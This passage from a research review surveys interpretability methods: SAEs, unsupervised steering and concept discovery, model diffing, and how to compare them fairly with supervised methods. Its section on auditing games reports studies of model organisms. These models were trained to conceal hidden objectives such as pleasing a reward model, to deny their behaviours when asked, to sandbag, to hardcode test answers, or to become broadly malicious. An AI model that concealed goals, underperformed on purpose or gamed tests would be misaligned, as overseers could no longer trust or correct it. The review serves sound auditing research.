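A second experiment chose latents without any labels. Zhang and colleagues gave every latent a score, added the writing directions to the activation in proportion to these scores $s$, and adjusted the scores to minimise the entropy of the next-token probabilities $p$:

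$$\min_s\; \mathbb E\Big[-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big], \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(h + W_d\, s)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the model. Entropy is low when almost all the probability is on one token, so the highest-scoring latents are those that make the model more confident. The same procedure would work for any other property computable from the output. But someone still has to think of the property, and the researchers took the idea of using confidence from earlier work on reasoning.

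On AIME25, the confidence vector cut the number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and the number of backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question. The researchers also tried all their vectors on two sets of questions from other fields:

| Average number of steps | GPQA: reflection | GPQA: backtracking | KnowLogic: reflection | KnowLogic: backtracking |
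|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.2 | 11.8 | 35.6 | 5.4 |
| Each behaviour's own vector, steering down | 45.4 | 6.5 | 26.0 | 2.3 |
| Confidence vector, steering down | 37.3 | 6.9 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

The confidence vector reduced reflection more than the reflection vector did. A model that is sure of a step has less reason to check it, so reflection may partly result from low confidence. But the result also means that the confidence vector isn't a disentangled feature for any one of the three behaviours. The reported results for the other two vectors show how each changes the behaviour it is named for, but not whether the reflection vector also affects backtracking.

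Combining three of the confidence vectors, with strengths fitted to each question, raised accuracy by up to 4.66 percentage points and cut the model's token use by 13.69%.

### Thirty answers to one prompt

Some methods find patterns without training an SAE. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, have a model answer the same prompt 30 times, with enough randomness that the answers vary. They average the second-to-last layer's activations over each answer and apply PCA to the resulting 30 vectors. Because the prompt never changes, the two axes of greatest variance should show the main ways the model's answers differ.

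The researchers name an axis by adding it to the activations with a strength of 0.6, subtracting it with the same strength, and having another language model describe the difference between the two resulting texts in one word. In one example, the prompt was to write a message celebrating a project launch. The message began "Hey Team!" at one end of an axis and "Greetings esteemed colleagues" at the other, and the second model called this axis "Formality".

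Eight people judged the results for 20 prompts. They first listed up to five controls they would like for each prompt. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axis names matched a requested control. The two axes covered an average of 43.6% of each person's requests, and the maximum possible with two axes was 51.7%. The same people then read the steered texts and rated the names mostly or highly accurate 75.6% of the time.

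The match rate depends heavily on how strictly a match is defined. Mallavarapu and Gu used a similarity threshold loose enough to accept "Snarkiness" for "Sarcasm". In one run, 62.5% of the names matched at that threshold, but only 25% did when the words had to be identical. Applying PCA to embeddings of the answers' text instead of the model's activations gave a match rate of 38.4%, and those axes mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. The activations therefore seem to add something that the text embeddings lack.

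The method did much worse on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of the names matched. PCA picks out whatever varies most, as did the searches for truth that found Alice's opinion, and in this model differences in formatting dominated the leading axes.

The search used no labels, and human judgement was used only for scoring. But the naming instructions assumed that each axis represented a single style. They told the language model to give one word for the style and not to name the subject, so an axis that tracked length or mixed two styles would still get a one-word style name. In the example, the formal message is also much longer and more grandiose than the casual one, so the axis probably isn't only about formality. Mallavarapu and Gu did not control for length or test whether moving along one axis left other qualities unchanged. In their preliminary experiments, supervised contrastive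 vectors steered more strongly than the unsupervised ones.

Another drawback of the scoring is that a name counts as correct only if it matches something people had already thought of, so an axis for a style nobody had imagined would count as an error.

### The concepts behind a yes or a no

Sometimes people can identify a behaviour but don't know what causes it. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal and colleagues look for the concepts behind such a behaviour without having labels for them.

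Suppose a prompt contains a short biography and asks whether the person earns a six-figure salary. A model usually says yes for doctors and no for painters. It says yes more often for male accountants than for female ones. The biographies fall into four groups by their probability of "yes": people with high-income jobs, men with medium-income jobs, women with medium-income jobs, and people with low-income jobs. A researcher can see these groups in the model's answers without knowing that occupation and gender explain them.

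The method trains an encoder $\tau$ that compresses an activation $g(x)$ into a few numbers, two in this case. One part of the objective requires a simple classifier to predict the group from these numbers. This requirement discards irrelevant information, but each number can still mix gender with occupation, as the rotated Gaussians mixed size with brightness.

The other part removes the mixing. For every two groups $k$ and $l$, the method learns a shift $\delta_{kl}$ that changes only one of the numbers. It then minimises

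$$\min_{i,j}\; \big\lVert \tau(g(x_j^{\,l})) - \tau(g(x_i^{\,k})) - \delta_{kl} \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_i^{\,k}$ is an example from group $k$ and $x_j^{\,l}$ one from group $l$. The minimum means that only the best-matching pair has to fit. A male accountant and a similar female accountant are in different groups and differ only in gender, so the shift between them fits if one of the two numbers stands for gender alone. If both numbers were mixtures, the same change would alter both.

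Sridhar also worked on the sparse shift autoencoder, which uses a similar argument but needs pairs of texts as input. Goyal and colleagues' method finds suitable pairs itself. They prove that it identifies the concepts up to order and scale under two assumptions. The groups must depend on the concepts in a log-linear way, and for each concept, changing it alone must move some example from one particular group to another. A concept that only matters in combination with others would break the second assumption, which is hard to verify when the concepts are unknown.

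The test used real biographies with simulated answers. Labels for gender and occupation determined each biography's group, so the groups carried much of the information the method was supposed to recover. The table shows scores on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Disentanglement here means only that each number the method produces tracks one concept, and informativeness is how much information those numbers together carry about the concepts.

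| Source of the two numbers | Disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder trained to predict the groups, without the shifts | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| SAE latents that best predict the groups (best layer) | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| SAE latents chosen with gender and occupation labels (best layer) | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The shifts account for most of the improvement in disentanglement. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained to predict the groups. Still, the comparison shows that a general-purpose SAE may not have one latent for each concept that matters to a given behaviour.

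In a second test, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful prompts, harmless ones, and harmless ones that look harmful, and grouped them by how likely the model was to refuse. They identified refusals by phrases such as "I am sorry". When they plotted the two learned numbers, the three kinds of prompt separated along the axes, which the researchers interpreted as harmfulness and topic. To interpret the axes this way, they had to know which kind of prompt each point represented.

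They left steering to future work. The method aims to find concepts that cause a behaviour, but they haven't yet shown that changing one of the two numbers inside the model changes whether it refuses, or that the other number would stay the same.

### Comparing what models write

The activations can come from a different model than the one being studied. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run text written by other models through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE of about 65,000 latents from the interpretability company Goodfire. For each text, they record which latents are active on at least one token. A latent that is active on far more of one model's answers than another's suggests a difference between the two models.

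They collected answers to 1,000 chat prompts from Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, and nine other leading models of the time. A language model rewrote the descriptions of the 200 latents with the largest differences and turned them into at most ten hypotheses. A language model, prompted separately, then checked every answer for each hypothesised property without using the latents.

Grok 4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models. For example, one riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok 4 pointed out that there was no basket, then gave an answer for each reading of the question. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post on the same project, had described Grok 4 as more careful than other models to state its assumptions.

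Nobody had to suggest this behaviour in advance, and the check makes it a credible finding about what Grok 4 wrote, though not about how Grok 4 works internally. The latents belong to Llama, so researchers can't use them to steer Grok 4 or to test whether changing one of its behaviours leaves the others unchanged.

The descriptions of latents can also be unhelpful. When Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary answers with versions rewritten in an "imaginative" tone, the latent with the largest difference was described as being about groups gathering to share stories. In the earlier post, 537 different latents had the same description, "Offensive request from the user", and one described as being about black holes responded to the word "black".

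Jiang and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They searched 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, a model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, for properties of prompts and responses that tended to occur together. They noticed that responses to certain maths prompts often included the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts that varied five features, such as whether the question had several parts and whether it included a character. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase when a question had both of these features, sometimes even in answers to coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it.

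This resembles the search for an unknown trigger, and it succeeded without labels. Varying the features separately also helped to show which ones mattered, although these were features of the prompts, not of the activations. However, the trigger wasn't a secret, because Tulu-3's developers had written in their own paper that they told the model generating the training data to use the phrase.

### Asking a language model for the differences

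A much simpler way to compare two models is to have a language model read their answers to each prompt and list the differences. Jiang and colleagues tried this too, then either summarised or clustered the listed differences. The table shows how many million tokens each approach used.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
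| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B, the model it was built from | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a note that it was being evaluated or deployed | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The SAE approach was cheaper, mainly because it can reuse each text's activations in every comparison. Its hypotheses also described larger differences on average. More of its hypotheses passed the check in the comparisons between leading models, but about the same number passed with each approach in the other two comparisons.

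These results don't show that SAEs would beat the best language models. Most of these experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it was cheap, and more capable models have come out since. The number of tokens the language model uses also depends on the details of the procedure. For the comparison with Vicuna-7B, Nick and Lily had earlier reported 3.3 million tokens, about twice the later figure. The SAE approach also needs a language model to describe latents and to write and check the hypotheses.

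The measure of success may also favour the SAE, whose hypotheses tended to be narrow, such as asking a clarifying question. Narrow properties are easier to count reliably than the broader ones the language model proposed, such as flawed reasoning, but the broader ones may matter more. Both approaches rank differences by how common they are, so a dangerous behaviour that appeared in one answer out of 1,000 would rank low.

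A test with known answers gives clearer evidence. The researchers hid ten unusual texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis, some discussed baseball rules in slang, and some gave conservative economic opinions in academic language. Latents for these combinations appeared together in the SAE's results. The language model found the combinations inconsistently, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. But a person has to read through the SAE's long list of candidate pairs to find the interesting ones.

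### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones, which they say explains the mixed record of SAEs. In AxBench, for instance, every method received the concept in advance. A prompt or a probe works well in that situation, but neither can list concepts that nobody has specified.

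In a study of news headlines, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how many people clicked, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The researchers didn't need labels for the concepts, but they did need every headline labelled with its number of clicks.

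A latent can also be useful for discovery when it is too inaccurate to use as a detector. For example, a latent that responds to only half of the headlines that express surprise would detect surprise badly, but it could still lead researchers to suspect that surprise attracts clicks. They could then test the idea by labelling the headlines for surprise directly, without the latent. Jiang and colleagues similarly checked Grok 4's answers without the latents.

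The distinction is less sharp in practice. Jiang and colleagues also used SAEs to act on known concepts, by searching collections of 10,000 texts for a property that someone had described. The SAEs generally matched or beat the other methods. When the search was for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, a standard embedding method returned a text about loops, while the SAE method returned a text that repeated itself.

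Methods other than SAEs can also discover concepts. Mallavarapu and Gu needed only PCA and 30 answers, and Goyal and colleagues recovered occupation and gender better with a method designed for that purpose than with SAEs. RISE did use an SAE, but mostly to control two behaviours that already had names.

Peng and colleagues have softened their claim. The paper's original title, as cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), ended with "not to act on known concepts". They dropped those words from the title of the 2026 conference version, where they acknowledge that results on known concepts are improving.

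They also use "unknown" in a modest sense, to mean any concept a researcher couldn't have named as the answer beforehand, even a familiar one such as surprise. A person can recognise such a concept as soon as it appears on a list, which may not be true of deception.

Once a search has produced a name for a behaviour, researchers could train a supervised direction for that behaviour. Mallavarapu and Gu propose this as the next step for their stylistic axes but haven't yet tested it.

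## Tests with behaviours planted by the experimenters

When a search turns up an unexpected behaviour in an ordinary model, nobody knows what else there was to find. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a behaviour. One group trains the behaviour into a model and keeps it secret, and a second group investigates the model and reports what it thinks is wrong. The second group has no labels for training or selection, but the first group knows the answer and can score the report. Researchers call the altered model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game.

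### The hidden-objective audit

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to have the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the separate model that rates answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Two later papers briefly describe the outcome second-hand. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found the objective. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) add in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified it by inspecting active SAE latents.

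The SAE was only one of several techniques in the audit. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. Neither second-hand account separates what the SAE contributed from what the teams could have learned from the model's outputs or training data, so three successes out of four don't show how much the SAE helped. A team could also name the objective without a disentangled feature, since an imprecise latent can be enough of a hint.

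Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team examine ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests. They say that such a game can expose weaknesses in a method but can't give a reliable detection rate. They also warn that identifying those models once the answers are known is weak evidence that the same technique would have worked without the answers.

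### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with a language-model agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chats that demonstrate it or on synthetic documents that describe it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only examples of good concealment, while KTO also penalised examples of confession. Combining the 14 behaviours with each planting method and each concealment method produced 56 models.

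The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and a language model counted the run as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, since a run could succeed with nine wrong guesses. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations.

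With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used only text, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. The agent succeeded in 53.2% of runs with similar help writing user messages, and in 51.6% with help choosing the first words of the model's reply. When the agent had to use these three techniques without the helper, it did no better than with chat alone.

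White-box tools, which read or change activations, did worse than the best black-box tools, which use only text. The table shows how much the five white-box tools changed the success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment by SFT | Concealment by KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations in chats | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

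SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. They were most useful for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, after latents about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. But with each of three other tools, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs. This model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, checking the tools' output against the known behaviour.

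In other cases the SAE provided useful clues, but the agent didn't follow them up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same latents, so AuditBench measures the combined performance of the SAE and the agent.

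The SAE tool was also limited because it listed the latents that were most active on 50 general questions without picking out the ones that training had changed. Many of the listed latents would have been just as active in the original Llama.

### A latent for a toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what narrow training had changed in a model to cause a side effect. Earlier work had found that GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write insecure code, becomes malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training on bad advice in many fields. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. This broad malice is closer to a natural behaviour than the behaviours in AuditBench, because the model's training data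 contained bad advice about cars, whereas AuditBench's training data demonstrated or described the behaviours directly.

They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on text from its original training data. To find the latents behind the change, they ran the model before and after fine-tuning on a set $E$ of 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. For each latent $i$ they computed the average increase

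$$\Delta_i = \mathbb E_{x \in E}\big[z_i^{\text{after}}(x)\big] - \mathbb E_{x \in E}\big[z_i^{\text{before}}(x)\big].$$

The researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation had increased most, and a language model graded the answers for misalignment. They kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The researchers called the strongest of these the toxic persona latent. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

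Wang and colleagues also measured how each latent affected different kinds of misbehaviour, which comes closer to the Paris test than naming a behaviour does. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less factually accurate. A latent for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. So the latents had partly separate effects, although no single latent reproduced the mixture of misbehaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

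This search used labels for selection, because someone had to choose prompts that reveal misalignment and write instructions for grading it. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, measuring the increases on the fine-tuning data instead. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person could read 100 latents and might well notice a toxic one. Testing which of them causes the misbehaviour is harder without a grader already instructed to detect it, and the researchers say they don't know how an unsupervised version of that step would perform.

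The latent also worked as an early warning, because its activity rose substantially when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers already knew which latent to watch, because they had found it in misaligned models.

They describe their case as fairly easy. The behaviour was known and easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes inside the model.

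### Two versions of a model as a weak label

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself labels every activation "before" or "after" training without human annotation. Both versions receive the same prompt, so its topic and wording largely cancel out, leaving what the training changed. The shared content of two texts cancels out in a similar way in a sparse shift autoencoder.

The label is weak because it marks every change from fine-tuning at once. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may become more harmful, but it may also represent medicine more strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the fine-tuned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, instead of with the original model, so that latents that shift only because of the field cancel out. The method ranks the remaining changes in several fields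 and gives priority to latents that appear in more than one ranking. A person then reads the latents' descriptions and makes the final choice. This comparison is more precise, but somebody has to know which training data are harmless, and that is a much stronger label than "after".

Even the weak label may be unavailable, because many frontier models have no natural reference model, as Szablewski and colleagues point out. In their experiments, methods generally did better when they compared the model with a reference than when they didn't. The reference model also has to lack the behaviour. If a model acquired a hidden tendency early in its original training, comparing it with a later checkpoint would miss the tendency because both would have it.

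An auditor could instead compare two unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of latents for two models. The paper presents the method as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", to be followed by rigorous checks. The label is even weaker here, because unrelated models differ in far more ways than two versions of the same model.

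### Traces of narrow training

The main objection to all these tests is that planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to find. Ordinary training covers a huge variety of text, but a model organism is trained on thousands of examples about one thing, which may leave traces in the model that a natural behaviour would not.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of planted behaviours in 33 model organisms. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted the average difference into the model's activations on another prompt and recorded which tokens it predicted. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top prediction was "Culinary".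 Depending on the model and the type of behaviour, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the planted behaviour.

An agent that saw these results, along with text generated by steering with the same differences, identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions. Fine-tuning that resembled ordinary chat training left few or no traces.

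The marks seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training example is about cakes, so the model can lower its loss by always representing cakes a little. When Minder and colleagues reset the activation along the average difference to its value in the original model, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, but two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

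Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the marks. One unrelated example for every ten relevant ones made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agents' average grade never exceeded the level for naming the general subject. But some of the models learned the false facts less well, so they may have been harder to audit partly because there was less to find.

### The same behaviour, trained seven ways

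Szablewski and colleagues trained the same three harmless behaviours into small models by seven methods, to separate the strength of a behaviour from the way it was planted. The behaviours were believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military contexts. The researchers adjusted the training until models trained by different methods showed each behaviour about equally often. The models still differed widely in how easily interpretability techniques could read the behaviour, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the base model and the technique.

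Mixing in unrelated data no longer had a consistent effect. One of their techniques was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing clearly lowered its accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Two other changes made behaviours harder to find more often:

- **Earlier training.** Szablewski and colleagues worked the behaviour into the data for a stage of the model's original training, instead of adding it afterwards.
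- **Distillation.** They trained a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the behaviour. The oracle's accuracy averaged 16.3% on these students, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained models.

The researchers suggest that a student model avoids the unnatural style of the original training data because it learns only from its teacher's answers. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. SAEs gave so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results.

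However, more realistic organisms aren't always harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training can also damage a model, so that auditors may learn less from it. They re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

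They also planted three biases in a medical setting, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 models. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with a gender bias revealed less about it if they had kept more of their chat quality. SAE latents helped the auditor find the racial bias, but so did both of the other white-box tools, and white-box tools did not help with every bias. The auditor also began with ten answers that showed the bias, which made the task considerably easier than searching for an unknown behaviour.

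Training can leave side effects unrelated to the planted behaviour. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) examined four of AuditBench's behaviours. Organisms trained in the usual way were 30 to 46 percentage points more likely to treat made-up entities as real than ones whose behaviour had been trained into an earlier checkpoint and then transferred. An auditing tool could detect this side effect and lead the auditor to the planted behaviour using a clue that a natural behaviour wouldn't provide.

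The objection mainly weakens the successes. If narrow training makes behaviours easier to find, the small benefit from SAEs in AuditBench is more discouraging, because SAEs added little even on an easier task. But the results on distilled models show that not every planted behaviour is easier to find, and nobody knows which training method produces behaviours most like those that arise by accident.

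### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that occurred naturally. They had a language model read thousands of ordinary conversations, flag odd responses and change the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function that returned random numbers from 2 to 11, but said the range was 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

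The researchers then gave another language model the original conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The model had either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools: an SAE, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with other predictors and after considerable effort to make the tools more useful.

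Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier to find because they put something out of place into the activations. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In the example with random numbers, the cause is in the prompt, and the auditor has to connect the parameter names to the error. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

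The task also differed from an auditing game because another model had already found each behaviour and proposed a cause, and the predictor only had to judge the proposal. An SAE would therefore have earned no credit for drawing attention to a behaviour nobody had noticed. The tools could read activations but not change them, because changing them could have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to guess.

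## What a fair comparison with supervised methods requires

Many comparisons so far have given one side an advantage. For example, RAVEL's scoring suited multi-task DAS, and the replies to AxBench left out latents that seemed unlikely to steer well. A fair comparison would have to remove such advantages, or at least measure them.

### Count every label

Every method should get the same label budget, which covers both training and selection. Labels used for scoring don't count towards it, because the organisers hold them and no method can use them.

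*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) shows that a few labels can help researchers choose among models trained without any. In this sequel to the earlier study of 12,000 models, the researchers trained over 52,000 on four sets of simple pictures, about 23,000 of them without labels. They then used labels for 100 pictures, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset, to score how well each model separated the factors behind the pictures. Two of the three measures they tried generally ranked the models much as a test with 10,000 further samples did. Selection worked almost as well when the labels were coarse or when 10% of them were random, and somewhat less well when they covered only two of the factors.

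The same 100 labels could also have gone into training. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained another 28,800 models with an extra loss term that rewards agreement with the labels, using 90 labels for training and 10 for selection. This approach beat selection alone in 70.5% of trials. When the labels covered only two factors, the two approaches tied, and training on the labels did better only when there were 1,000 of them. This exception matters for language models because nobody can list all the factors.

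The researchers also report that, on one dataset, models trained only on the labelled pictures did worse than models that also learned from unlabelled ones. A comparison of purely supervised and purely unsupervised methods may therefore leave out the best method, which combines the two.

These results may not carry over to SAEs. An image model of this kind describes a picture with only a few numbers, so matching those numbers to factors is much easier than finding one useful latent among 16,000. In AxBench, 144 labels per concept were enough to find latents that detected the concepts well, but not to find latents that steered better.

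Researchers who keep the best-looking of several runs are using their knowledge of the right answer, which is a form of supervision that is easy to overlook. Locatello and colleagues argue that researchers should make it explicit. The same applies when researchers name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Labels also take different amounts of time and money to produce, so two methods given the same number of labels may not have the same budget. Someone can look up Tokyo's continent in seconds, and a language model can write an example of a named concept for less than a cent, but an expert may need an hour to decide whether a long conversation was deceptive. A fairer comparison would count hours or money instead of labels, and would be repeated at several budgets, because the method that does better with ten labels may not do better with 1,000.

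### Fix the list of behaviours first

The list of behaviours can determine which method performs best. A list that people write for a benchmark favours supervised methods, because people tend to choose concepts they can label. A list made from descriptions of SAE latents, like the one in AxBench, both helps and handicaps the SAE.

A better list of behaviours would come from a source unconnected with any of the methods, such as users' complaints, incident reports or odd responses in ordinary conversations. The organisers would fix the list in advance and count a method as failing on any behaviour for which it has no feature. Otherwise a method could get a higher average score by having no features for the difficult behaviours.

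No source is completely neutral, though. Complaints mostly concern conspicuous behaviours, and any list of known behaviours leaves out the ones nobody has noticed. Reporting results separately for several sources would at least show whether which method wins depends on the source.

### Score effect and isolation with equal tuning

An average of effect and isolation, such as RAVEL's Disentangle score, can hide a failure at either. Suppose that feature A changes the target in 20% of swaps and preserves other behaviours in 95%, while feature B manages 60% and 55%. Both average 57.5%, although A hardly works. The harmonic mean of effect $C$ and isolation $I$,

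$$\frac{2CI}{C+I},$$

gives A about 33% and B about 57%. It also gives zero to an intervention that does nothing, which scores about half under the ordinary average. But B is still badly entangled, so a study should report both numbers as well.

A study can measure isolation only for the behaviours on its list. The model itself may entangle two of these behaviours, so the best result from any supervised method can serve as a rough ceiling on isolation. When the attributes are known, the control test of Makelov and colleagues also gives credit to features that divide the information in an unfamiliar way.

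The effect and isolation of steering both depend on its strength, so every method needs the same chance to find a good strength. AxBench chose among 14 strengths using five requests, or 70 graded answers per concept. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 answers per latent, using 20 strengths and 20 requests. The experimenter learns from each grade whether the concept appeared, so these grades are also selection labels and should count towards the label budget.

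The same goes for adjustments to the procedure itself. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned two of its settings by hand according to how well the steered answers expressed the concept. They used one layer and seven of their 11 forums for tuning and held out another layer and the other four forums, so one can check whether the settings work elsewhere.

The same amount of tuning may help some methods more than others. A method that works only in a narrow range of strengths needs a finer search, and a prompt has no strength to adjust, though experimenters can rewrite it. Experimenters could plot isolation against effect at every strength and compare methods where their effects are equal, to avoid relying on one chosen strength.

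### Prompts, word counts and random directions

Simple baselines help show what a score means. Prompting is an alternative way to control a model, though not to explain it, and it tests whether the behaviour can be produced without changing activations. Counting words tests whether the concept can be detected from a dataset's vocabulary alone, as it largely could in AxBench. A detector's success is more impressive when word counts do poorly, but word counts doing well doesn't prove that the detector also relies on words.

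A baseline of random directions tests whether unsupervised training contributed anything. It is needed because even a random dictionary can look useful when labels are used to choose among its latents. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which some directions stayed at or near their random starting values. The table shows results for one SAE design with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent, chosen with labels, predicts a concept, and chance is 0.5. For RAVEL, the researchers chose latents with a labelled mask, as in SAEBench.

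| Version of the SAE | Variance reconstructed | Probing accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Writing directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Writing directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Reading directions fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such baselines match trained SAEs, so current scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. The results support a weaker version of this claim. On RAVEL, where doing nothing scores about half, holding the writing directions fixed removed most of the SAE's advantage. But across three layers of two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on RAVEL and 21 of 30 on probing. At two of those layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, so a near-tie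 there is weak evidence about random directions.

Only the version with directions near their random values matched the trained SAE on RAVEL, and "near" leaves a lot of room. Each writing direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction $r$. It could therefore become

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction of length 1 at right angles to $r$. If $u$ is a concept's direction, $w$ has a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.02. These latents could still learn a good deal. However, when the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with the concept, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68. The labelled mask may be combining many imprecise latents into a useful subspace. A fair comparison should therefore give the random dictionary the same labelled selection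 as the trained one.

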